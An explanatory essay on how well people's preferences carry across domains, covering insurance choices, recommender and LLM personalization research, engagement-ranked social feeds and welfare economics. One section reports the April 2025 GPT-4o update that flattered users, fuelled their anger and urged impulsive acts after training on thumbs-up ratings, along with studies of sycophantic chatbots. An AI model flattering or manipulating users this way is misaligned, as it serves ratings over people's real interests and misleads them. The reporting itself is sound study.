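Einav and colleagues studied workers at Alcoa, an American aluminium producer, which introduced new benefits in 2004. Employees chose their levels of health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and how much of their pension contributions to put into low-risk funds. The options within each domain differed almost only in how much financial risk they left to the employee, so the researchers could rank them from riskiest to safest.

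To estimate how closely the choices were related, one of their methods assumes that each insurance choice reflects an underlying attitude that follows a bell curve. If two attitudes jointly follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that someone above the median in one is also above it in the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. For some of the Alcoa choices, the results are:

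| Choices | Correlation | Chance that someone more cautious than the median in one is also more cautious in the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.77 | 78% |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.55 | 69% |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.29 | 59% |
| Health insurance and pension | 0.06 | 52% |

Predictions are better for people with unusual attitudes. If caution in two domains has a correlation of 0.3, someone who is two standard deviations above average in one has about a 74% chance of being above the median in the other.

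Sick people might buy more of every kind of insurance without being more cautious than healthy people, so Einav and colleagues adjusted for each employee's predicted and actual claims. The correlations fell only slightly. For example, the one between health and drug insurance fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

An employee's five other benefit choices explained about 23% of the variation in health insurance choices, while age, sex, pay, job tenure and other background facts explained about 4%. With drug insurance, the closest domain, left out, the other four choices still explained 8%. But the insurance choices explained only 0.4% of the variation in pension choices, about a tenth of what the background facts explained.

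By 2004, the company had replaced all the health insurance options it offered employees in 2003, and the correlation between an employee's old choice and her new one was only about 0.20. The same method gives correlations of 0.16 to 0.60 between choices of different kinds of insurance in 2004. An employee's other insurance choices were therefore about as informative as her health insurance choice from the year before, when the options were different. Between 2004 and 2005, when the options stayed the same, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.9. Einav and colleagues presume this was because people left their old choices in place. A developer could easily mistake this inertia for a very stable preference.

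The comparison with the previous year may make consistency across domains look stronger than it is. Employees chose all their insurance during the same period, on the same worksheet. Someone who ticked the most generous option all the way down the page would look consistently cautious, and about a quarter of employees did choose the safest option in all five insurance domains. Leaving out people who might have accepted the default options hardly changed the correlations, but that doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as always ticking the most generous option.

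These correlations could also be too low. Suppose 100 employees rank in the same order of caution in two domains, each with a safe and a risky option. In one domain the safe option is so cheap that only the boldest employee refuses it, and in the other it is so expensive that only the most cautious employee buys it. The correlation between their choices would be about 0.01, even though everyone's attitude to risk is consistent.

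### How many people fit a single level

Because of this problem, Einav and colleagues also counted the employees whose choices could fit a single level of risk aversion. For each domain, they allowed one adjustment shared by all employees, to account for things like a general tendency to underestimate the chance of disability. With these adjustments, about 30% of employees were consistent across all six domains and 38% across the five kinds of insurance. Most of that 38% always chose the safest option, a pattern almost any model can explain.

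Without the adjustments, very few employees were consistent across all six domains (5.3% in the paper's text, 8% in its table). Allowing an adjustment for the pension alone raised the share to 28%, nearly as high as when every domain was adjusted. Employees' apparent caution therefore differed mainly between the pension and the insurance, rather than from one kind of insurance to another.

The pension may be an exception because people think about investments differently from insurance, or because they choose investments less carefully. The correlation between health insurance and pension choices was higher among employees who adjusted their investments during the year (0.08) than among those who didn't (0.05), and higher among the best paid (0.08) than the worst paid (0.03). People who make fewer mistakes may have more consistent attitudes, or their choices may reveal equally consistent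 attitudes more accurately. All of these correlations are too small to be useful for predicting what one employee will do.

The size of the stakes also matters. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' choices of deductible in three kinds of property insurance with their choices of limit in two kinds of liability insurance. A limit is the most the insurer will pay, so it can involve far larger sums than a deductible. The ranking of households from most to least cautious was stable across choices with similar stakes but not across choices with very different ones, and differences in wealth or access to credit didn't seem to explain this. Alcoa's employees were mostly choosing between options that differed by a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, which probably helped make their choices look consistent.

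### Surveys, games, patience and generosity

A person's attitude to risk can also seem to vary because researchers measure it in different ways. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questionnaires, some were tasks with real money at stake, and others asked how often people did risky things in daily life. The questionnaires correlated only weakly with the tasks. But they did reveal a general willingness to take risks, which extended to real activities such as smoking and was very stable among 109 people who took the tests again six months later.

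Weber and colleagues had found a similar gap on a smaller scale. In a card game, their students chose five times between a sure payment and a gamble with a higher possible payoff. The number of gambles they took had a correlation of only 0.28 with their answers about financial risk and 0.24 with their answers about ethics. Five choices are a very unreliable measure, so measurement error would produce a weak correlation even if the game and the questionnaire measured the same attitude. The students' reports of their recent behavior were more closely related to their answers. For health, ethics and recreation, these reports had correlations between 0.64 and 0.74 with answers in the same domain, and mostly much lower correlations with answers in other domains.

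The evidence on patience is similar. *Individual laboratory-measured discount rates predict field behavior* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2008) measured how strongly 555 people preferred money now to more money later, and compared this with habits such as smoking and exercise. No single habit had a correlation above 0.28 with patience, and many had almost none. Patience still predicted the habits at least as well as age, sex or education did. Combining several habits into one score raised the correlation to as much as 0.38. A habit such as smoking has many causes besides patience, including whether a person's friends smoke, and some of these cancel out in a combined score.

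Generosity seems to carry over between closely related decisions. In *Econographics* (2023), Chapman, Dean and colleagues measured 21 aspects of decision-making in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, with real money at stake. The measures fell into six clusters, one of which included giving money away, trusting a stranger with it and repaying someone else's trust. These are all decisions about sharing small sums with strangers in a single survey, so the cluster is weak evidence about how someone treats their tenants or family.

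### How far to carry a preference

How well a person's preferences in one domain predict those in another depends largely on how similar the domains are. Suppose a user's choice of prescription drug insurance puts her one standard deviation above average in caution, higher than about 84% of people. If caution in drug insurance and health insurance has a correlation of 0.55, an assistant's best estimate of her caution in health insurance is 0.55 standard deviations above average, or higher than about 71% of people. For her pension, where the correlation is 0.06, it should estimate that she is about average. These estimates only place her relative to other people, so to predict her actual choice, the assistant also needs data on what other people choose in the new domain.

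These correlations come from domains that were easy to compare. Every decision studied at Alcoa was about money, and the options could be ranked from risky to safe. The length of an email and the detail in an insurance comparison have no such common scale, and even "short" means something different in each. Marta's assistant would have done better to start with what most people want when they compare insurance policies, and to wait for her first few insurance choices before assuming she was different.

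## Whether AI systems can carry preferences from one domain to another

Marta's assistant carried a single phrase, "prefers brevity", from emails to insurance. Developers have built more careful methods for using what someone did in one domain to make predictions about her in another that she is new to. Each method assumes that the two domains have something in common.

### Four methods and what they assume

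Many recommender systems, which suggest products or films, represent each user and each item as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. They learn these from past purchases and score an item for a user by

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …,

where the u's are the user's numbers and the v's are the item's. The numbers have no labels, but one of them might come to track how expensive an item is. Kang and Lee (2026), in *Multi-TAP*, describe how developers extended this to a second domain. Early systems used shoppers who had bought in both domains to learn a rule for converting, say, an electronics vector into a kitchenware vector. Later ones split each user's vector into a part that both domains share and a part for each domain alone. These methods assume that people who resemble each other as buyers of electronics also resemble each other as buyers of kitchenware.

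A written persona describes the user in sentences instead of numbers. In Kang and Lee's own system, a language model writes five short personas for each shopper in each domain, covering price, quality, popularity, familiarity with each category and range of categories. Another model turns the sentences into vectors. This approach assumes that a sentence such as "prefers cheaper items" means the same thing in both domains. Kang and Lee make that assumption more plausible by sorting prices into low, medium and high within each category, so a cheap laptop doesn't count as more extravagant than an expensive cable.

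A developer can also put a person's stored history from one domain into a language model's prompt and ask the model to predict their preferences in another. This doesn't require data on other people who were active in both domains, but it assumes that the model can use general knowledge to pick out the relevant purchases from a history that may be hundreds of thousands of words long.

The fourth method changes the model itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a language model's original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, which can be different for each user. With only a few examples, these weights can easily fit accidents. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, therefore start from extra weights that worked well across many users and domains, and penalize moving away from them. The strength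 of the penalty is

(1 + αH) / K,

where K is the number of examples from the new domain, H is the model's uncertainty about them on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is a constant. If αH is 0.5, the strength is 1.5 with one example and 0.3 with five, so the model can adapt more as evidence accumulates, much as in partial pooling. The assumption is that a starting point that suits the old domains also suits the new one.

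### What electronics reviews reveal about kitchen products

*MEMORYCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the review histories of 323 real Amazon reviewers who were active in books, electronics, personal care, and home and kitchen products. Language models predicted how many stars each person had given to their three most recent home and kitchen products, using only that person's reviews from other domains.

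| History in the prompt | GPT-5's average error, in stars | Claude Sonnet 4's average error, in stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| Electronics | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Books, electronics and personal care | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Book history alone helped little, and on many measures the models did about as well with no history. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little books have in common with the other products. Brand, durability and function matter for headphones and kettles, but not for novels.

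Pooling the three sources gave GPT-5 its best results at ranking products by how much the person would want them, perhaps because a useful clue could come from any domain. But GPT-5 predicted star ratings better from the electronics history alone. Software that selects or condenses the pooled history sometimes helped. One such system, A-Mem, cut GPT-5's error from 0.35 to 0.32, while another, ReadAgent, raised it to 0.41.

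Comparing predictions made with and without a person's history exaggerates how much the models learned about that person's preferences, because a model with no reviews in its prompt has no examples of how anybody uses the five-star scale. If 82% of the ratings were five stars, 10% four, 5% three, 1% two and 2% one, always guessing five would give an average error of 0.31, about as low as GPT-5's error with the electronics history. A model might learn to guess high from a stranger's reviews, and the person's own reviews would also show whether she gives everything five stars, which is a rating habit rather than a preference between products.

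The weak effect of book history is some evidence against this explanation, because book reviews also show how a person uses the scale. But people may rate books differently from home products. When GPT-5 had histories from the same domain as the product, its error was 0.33 for books and 0.26 for home products, though the two groups of reviewers were different. If opinions of books vary more, a book history is a worse guide to how someone rates home products.

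These shoppers were also unusual, with an average of 973 reviews each. They had chosen every product they rated, so the errors don't measure how well a model could predict what they would refuse to buy.

### Similar products, shared facts and general traits

A person's electronics reviews can help predict her kitchen reviews for at least three reasons. Some of the products are similar, so if she complains about a noisy computer fan, she may later complain about a noisy extractor fan. Her reviews may also reveal circumstances that affect what she buys in many domains, such as a tight budget or a baby at home. If she mentions a baby monitor, for example, she will probably want a stair gate. Finally, she may have a general trait, such as caution, that leads her to choose well-tested products of every kind.

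Where the history is useful depends on which of these explanations is right. A dislike of noise is relevant to other appliances but not to insurance. A fact about a household, such as the presence of a baby, may be relevant in many domains, but it can become outdated as the baby grows up. Only a general trait would justify applying a preference in a domain with different products and no connection to the known facts.

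Even price preferences seem to carry over poorly between similar products. Kang and Lee grouped shoppers in each category of electronics by whether they tended to buy low-, medium- or high-priced items. For some pairs of categories, such as car electronics and GPS devices, only about 31% of people in a price group for one category were in the same group for the other. If each group held a third of shoppers, chance would give 33%. Some of this inconsistency must be noise, because people in the data Kang and Lee used to test their recommender had only about 25 electronics purchases each, spread over many categories. One unusual purchase could move someone to a different group.

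To isolate a general trait, a researcher could choose two domains whose products share no brands or features and delete any mention of income, home or family from the histories. She would then predict the same shopper's ratings using histories from different people. The errors in this table are invented:

| History in the prompt | Average error | What could explain the improvement on the row above |
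| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.43 | |
| A random reviewer's | 0.37 | How reviewers in general use the scale |
| A reviewer's with the same budget, household and average rating | 0.34 | Facts and rating habits |
| The shopper's own | 0.33 | Something else about her, possibly a trait |

Here the shopper's own history reduces the error by 0.10, but a general trait could account for only 0.01 of that. Before attributing even that 0.01 to a trait, the researcher should check that the effect appears in several unrelated pairs of domains and agrees with a separate measure, such as a personality questionnaire.

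### Users constructed to have a personality

*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system could use the Big Five personality traits to connect preferences across domains. For example, someone who avoids small talk and finds parties draining would probably prefer a quiet Saturday activity, even if she has never mentioned Saturdays.

They first tested this with PrefEval, an existing set of 1,000 preferences, each with a question and four possible answers, one of which fits the preference. They labelled every preference and answer by the trait it expressed, such as high openness or low extraversion. They then had a language model answer 200 questions without showing it the preference that went with each one. In most conditions, they showed it preferences about other subjects instead.

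| Preferences in the prompt | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.25% |
| Five that express various traits | 67.5% |
| Five that express the same trait as the correct answer | 82.5% |
| Five that express the same trait and two that don't match | 72.9% |

The mixed preferences added 21 percentage points, perhaps because seeing any preferences led the model away from generic answers. Sharing a trait added another 15.

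A language model generated the preference statements and questions, and Zhao and colleagues assembled each "user" from statements with the same label. They also chose the questions by trait, so the correct answer was always consistent with the user's other preferences. This ruled out the exceptions found in real people, such as someone who finds parties draining but loves a packed football stadium. The 82.5% result shows that a model can recognize and apply a common trait when the user's history has been arranged to contain one. It provides no evidence about how often real people's preferences follow such a pattern, and the correlations between people's choices in different domains suggest that the pattern is often weak.

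Zhao and colleagues also generated 1,200 new preferences and questions, with equal numbers for high and low levels of each trait. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, answered 26% of the questions correctly when given no preferences, 29% with mixed ones and 63% with matching ones. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% with matching preferences. In most retests, people repeat their earlier choices far less often than that, which suggests that the constructed users were more consistent than real people.

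In a small check with real people, fifteen volunteers took a personality test and then answered questions designed for someone with their strongest trait. They preferred the intended answer 91% of the time. Showing that the trait was responsible would require giving the same questions to people with the opposite trait, because an answer that appeals to introverts may also appeal to extraverts.

Real histories don't come with trait labels either. When a standard search tool chose which preferences to show Gemma, it favoured those on similar topics, and accuracy was 30%. Training the tool to look for preferences that expressed the same trait raised accuracy to 43%, still 20 points below the result with labels.

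### How much five examples contribute

Wang and colleagues trained their LoRA method on ten domains from HiCUPID, a benchmark for personalized assistants, and tested it on five others: politics, music, finance, beauty and food. Their main measure is the win rate, the share of tests in which an automatic evaluator prefers the assistant's answer to a reference answer. The win rate was 79.4% in the training domains and averaged 73.2% in the new ones. The paper reports this drop as 5.98 percentage points, although its published win rates imply 6.18. The win rates of other methods fell by between 11.4 and 18.8 points.

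The assistant had seen five examples of the user's preferred answers in the new domain. Without them, its win rate there was 59.5%, about 20 points below its win rate in the training domains. The transfer loss was therefore small mostly because the assistant learned quickly from the new examples, rather than because it carried preferences over from the training domains. In a separate test, a single example raised the win rate from 54.7% to 66.9%.

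Some of the method's advantage also didn't depend on the individual user. For users with no history, it won 43.5% of comparisons, while the best rival won 20.7%. These users had no recorded preferences to carry over, so the gain must have come from better general knowledge of how to answer in the new domain.

Wang and colleagues describe HiCUPID's domains as "controlled" and the questions in a second benchmark, LaMP-QA, as naturally occurring. The loss on LaMP-QA was similar, at 5.45 points compared with 12.75 for the best rival, and this is probably better evidence about questions that people really ask. However, a model judged the answers on both benchmarks, so a high win rate doesn't establish that the user would have preferred those answers.

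### Whether written personas help

Kang and Lee tested their personas on real Amazon shoppers. The recommender ranked tens of thousands of products and scored a hit if the person went on to buy one of its top five. When it used electronics purchases to recommend home products, its hit rate was 3.23%. LightGCN, a recommender that used only home purchases, reached 1.77%.

This gain can't be credited to the personas alone, because Kang and Lee added personas, product descriptions and the second domain to LightGCN together. They also compared five separate personas with a single combined one, which measures the benefit of splitting personas up rather than of using them at all. Splitting them raised the hit rate from 3.77% to 4.09% when sports purchases predicted clothing, and from 1.99% to 2.08% in the other direction. Both increases are smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs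 of the five-persona system (0.58 and 0.19 points).

### When carrying a preference over does harm

Using information from another domain can make predictions worse than ignoring it, which researchers call negative transfer. Kang and Lee tested CUT, a method designed to filter out irrelevant information from the other domain, on top of LightGCN. Adding electronics purchases raised the hit rate for home products from 1.77% to 1.96%, but adding home purchases lowered the hit rate for electronics from 2.21% to 1.57%. The other four existing cross-domain methods they tested also did worse than plain LightGCN at recommending electronics.

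Language models can be misled in a similar way. In the PrefEval test, adding two mismatched preferences to five matching ones lowered accuracy by almost ten points. On Zhao and colleagues' own questions, the average drop was only about one point, but mixed preferences had a much larger effect on some questions. When the right answer suited an extravert, Gemma got 27.5% right with no preferences and 2.5%, far below chance, with five mixed ones.

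Some harmful transfer may be mistaken for success. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to relax after a busy day. Their assistant suggests a walk through a historic neighbourhood, some reading about history and then the user's favourite bubble tea. They present this as better than a rival's suggestion to read about urban design because it combines several known preferences. But a tired user might prefer to lie down, and an evaluator that rewards answers for using what is known about the user may not detect when a preference is irrelevant.

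Whether to apply a preference in a new domain also depends on how bad a mistake would be, as with Gumbo's unrequested suggestions. Suppose a shorter insurance comparison would save Marta 5 minutes if she wanted one, but leaving out an exclusion she cared about would be as bad for her as losing 20 minutes. Her assistant should then shorten it only if it is more than 20 / (5 + 20), or 80%, sure. Among Alcoa's employees, caution about short-term disability insurance predicted caution about long-term disability insurance slightly less reliably than that, even though those two choices are far more alike than an email and an insurance policy.

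## When people choose what they do not value

Even if Marta's assistant could predict with certainty that she would choose the shorter insurance comparison, she might regret that choice when a pipe burst and her policy didn't cover it. A tool can predict a person's choices perfectly and still leave them worse off by their own standards. Much of the theory and evidence on this comes from research on social media, where companies have long used clicks and viewing time to decide what to show people.

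### An impulsive system and a reflective one

Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this example into a model of a user scrolling through posts or videos. The model gives the user two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of the user. System 2 thinks ahead and compares the feed with whatever else the user could be doing.

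Each item appeals to the user's system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, she moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she continues. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Once it doesn't, further items are worth nothing to her, but she stays until an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

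Let v be the average value of an item while system 2 is interested, and W the value of the time it takes. System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and system 1 adds another p/(1 − p). If she visits at all, the average session length T and net benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With v = 2 and W = 1, every item she wants leaves her 1 unit better off, and every extra item leaves her 1 unit worse off:

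| Feed | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting (q = 0.89, p = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Very moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 if she visited | −4 if she visited |

The more interesting feed and the moreish feed produce sessions of the same length, but the more interesting one is worth nine times as much to her. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. She avoids the very moreish feed because system 2 foresees that a visit would do her more harm than good. As the platform makes the original feed more moreish, sessions get longer until she suddenly quits. Average sessions can reach at most ten items this way, and at that length a visit is worth nothing to her.

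Even a user who isn't impulsive can stay longer and benefit less. If p is 0 and the platform replaces five items worth 2 each with ten worth 1.4 each, she stays twice as long but her net benefit falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that takes ten messages to fix a spreadsheet has the same fault.

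In this model, the platform's only goal is to benefit its users, but it goes wrong because it measures benefit by time spent. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this measure works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. To check its own content, a platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay, or look at how often they visit as well as how long they stay. It could also suggest a break partway through. If many people leave then, they were probably staying on impulse.

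### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

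| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see similar tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

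Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, which would normally suggest that they prefer it. People said they very slightly preferred it for tweets in general, but for political tweets they preferred to see the most recent ones. Engagement was therefore a particularly poor guide to what people wanted from political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user said they wanted to see similar ones. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Using hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided this problem, but the researchers chose that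 rule, not the users. The re-ranking may also have had few civil tweets from political opponents to promote, since each user had only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

People's answers about single tweets may not match their values either. Someone who values listening to her opponents could still answer "no" to every tweet they write.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured values more directly. In autumn 2024, they compared the self-stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in the posts available to them. A language model trained on human judgements classified the posts using Schwartz's 19 values. The average correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they had chosen to follow was 0.30. The correlation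 between their own values and those that X's ranking promoted was −0.15. In a replication, the correlation with the promoted values was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not match them, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to posts they object to. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. This suggests that a platform could match people's values better by relying on different kinds of behaviour. The evidence about replies is thin, though. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of such events, which would be about 65.

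### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

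OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this was common.

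Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

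The trial was unlikely to catch the mistake, because it relied on the same kind of evidence that had helped cause it. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, and testing with their ratings makes that model look like an improvement. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over such problems even when users' ratings looked good.

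### Whether people prefer agreeable answers

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer answers that may serve them worse. They first gave 11 AI models descriptions of personal disputes in which users of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

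The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was much less agreeable. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A similar experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts produced the same pattern.

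The agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be why people became less willing to make amends. But nobody checked who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologize. The study also measured people's intentions, not what they later did.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached more reassuring conclusions. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. For each decision, people said which way they were leaning and then either chatted with an AI model or went straight to their final choice. The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made final choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together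 if they had chatted than if they hadn't. Their errors on questions with correct answers were also smaller, so the chatbot's information seems to have outweighed its bias.

The researchers also tested a version instructed to be even more sycophantic. People rated it slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and less enjoyable (by 0.03), and were a little less likely to want it again.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared the usual amount of agreement with less, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may like roughly the amount that commercial models already provide. The topics also differed, and someone deciding how to invest has less reason to want reassurance than someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

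Asking people whether they feel sure of a decision wouldn't solve the problem. The more sycophantic chatbot increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, but seems to have improved their accuracy less.

### Deciding which choices count

OpenAI promised to block some updates that users like, which lets it overrule their ratings. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to decide when a person's choice should count as evidence of what is good for them.

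Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method in 2009 that still relies on choices. They separate what a person gets from the circumstances in which she chooses, such as the order of the options on a screen. The analyst decides which choices are relevant to welfare, and may leave out one she made because she misunderstood the options. The method ranks x as better for her than y only if, in the remaining choices, she never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x in some circumstances and y in others, the method leaves them unranked.

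Suppose Daniel publishes his furniture listings unedited ten times when the screen highlights "publish", and edits them ten times when it highlights "edit". The highlighting doesn't change the options, so the method can't determine whether publishing unedited or editing is better for him. Now suppose the screen hid the last line of the draft on the ten occasions when he published it. The analyst could exclude those ten choices because Daniel didn't know what he was publishing. The other ten would then suggest that editing is better for him.

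The word "never" makes this method hard to use with noisy data. Marta sent the long draft four times out of 50, so the method can't rank the two lengths unless the analyst can show that those four choices were mistakes.

Another approach is to use the preferences a person would have if she were calm, fully informed and reasoning well. In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi called preferences of this kind her true preferences. A developer can approximate them by asking people about a choice the next day, when they know how it turned out. But *Constructive Alignment* points out that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods of time, and it isn't clear which should take priority. When Marta reread her emails on a quiet afternoon in December, she noticed how curt they were, but she may have forgotten how many other tenants were waiting for a reply.

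A developer could also ask people about their values instead of inferring them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes collecting values from many people and writing each one on a "values card". People then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular context, and their judgments form a network called a moral graph. For example, one card might describe getting a repair done quickly, and another might describe making sure a worried person feels heard. If people judge the second value wiser when a tenant reports mould in a child's bedroom, the graph links the first card to the second for that context.

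This method compares reasons for acting, which a choice between two drafts doesn't reveal. But a moral graph describes what a group considers wise, so Marta may disagree with it. People's stated priorities can also be poor predictors of which answers they rate highly.

### Who decides what is a mistake

An analyst who discards some of a person's choices may be replacing that person's view with their own. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economists shouldn't act as therapists who try to improve people's decisions. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that economists who correct for mistakes tend to imagine a perfectly rational person trapped inside a flawed psychology, without evidence that such a person exists.

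Kleinberg and colleagues' model is open to this objection because they explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. In the moreish feed, the four extra items are worth nothing to her because the model leaves out whatever system 1 gets from them. If each were worth 2 units, like the items she wanted, the net benefit would be 9, the same as for the more interesting feed. Her behaviour would be identical, so someone has to decide whether an hour of celebrity gossip that she enjoyed but hadn't planned counts as a benefit.

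One reply is that the analyst can't avoid judging what is good for people. The platform has to show people something, and ranking posts by time spent assumes that system 1's choices are as good a guide to welfare as system 2's.

Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices only where there is evidence of a mistake, not because the analyst disapproves of them. This works well when the last line of a draft is hidden from the person choosing it, but it doesn't cover someone who knows what she is watching and wishes she would stop.

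Mistaken belief may explain why people prefer flattery. Praise is useful to a writer only if the chatbot would have praised a bad essay less. If she gives a flattering response a thumbs-up because she thinks it judged her essay fairly, her rating depends on a false belief. A developer could test this by telling people how often the model sides with users who are in the wrong, and checking whether their ratings change. If they still prefer the agreeable answers, mistaken belief isn't the explanation, and the developer would need a different justification for overruling their preference.

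The platform can also let people decide for themselves, for example with optional reminders to take a break. But if someone sets a reminder at noon and dismisses it at midnight, she has made two conflicting choices, and enforcing the first means deciding that her judgment was better at noon. A reminder she can dismiss is easier to defend than a limit she can't change, because it interrupts system 1 but leaves the final decision to her.

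### Whether preferences can capture values

Some philosophers and AI researchers see a more basic problem than mistaken or impulsive choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI developers should stop treating preferences as the basic components of values. It rejects the idea that an AI system serves one person by satisfying her preferences as far as possible, and many people by satisfying their combined preferences as far as possible.

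One of its arguments is that a utility function leaves out the meaning of a value. Marta can use her idea of considerate treatment to decide what to look for in a reply, such as whether it acknowledges the tenant's worry about the child, and to explain and criticize her own choices. She couldn't do any of this with only a score of 7 for one reply and 4 for another, even if the scores predict which one she will send.

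Another argument is that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose Marta can't decide between a frank reply, which admits that she ignored an earlier warning about the mould, and a gentle one that leaves this out. Adding the plumber's phone number makes the frank reply slightly better, but she still can't rank it against the gentle one. If the original replies had been equally good, the improved frank reply would be better than the gentle one. So she wasn't indifferent between them, and she didn't prefer either. A single utility function can't represent this, because it has to score one reply higher than the other or score them equally.

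The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. For example, an assistant that writes to tenants might be required never to promise a repair that nobody has arranged, even if its user tends to accept such promises.

Defenders of preferences can answer much of this. People have preferences about more than the options on a screen. Marta would rather be a considerate landlord than a curt one, and a full ranking of everything she cares about would include that preference. Defenders can also represent her indecision with several utility functions, one giving more weight to frankness and another to gentleness, and say that she prefers one reply to another only if every function scores it higher. These functions would still leave out what "considerate" means, though that meaning could help explain why she ranks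 the replies as she does.

Preferences also settle questions that lists of values leave open. Two landlords may both value honesty and kindness but write different letters, because they disagree about which matters more in a particular case. A person's own preferences also offer some protection against other people's ideas of what is good for her. Harsanyi defended preferences for this reason, arguing that someone's own wants have to be the final test of what is good for her.

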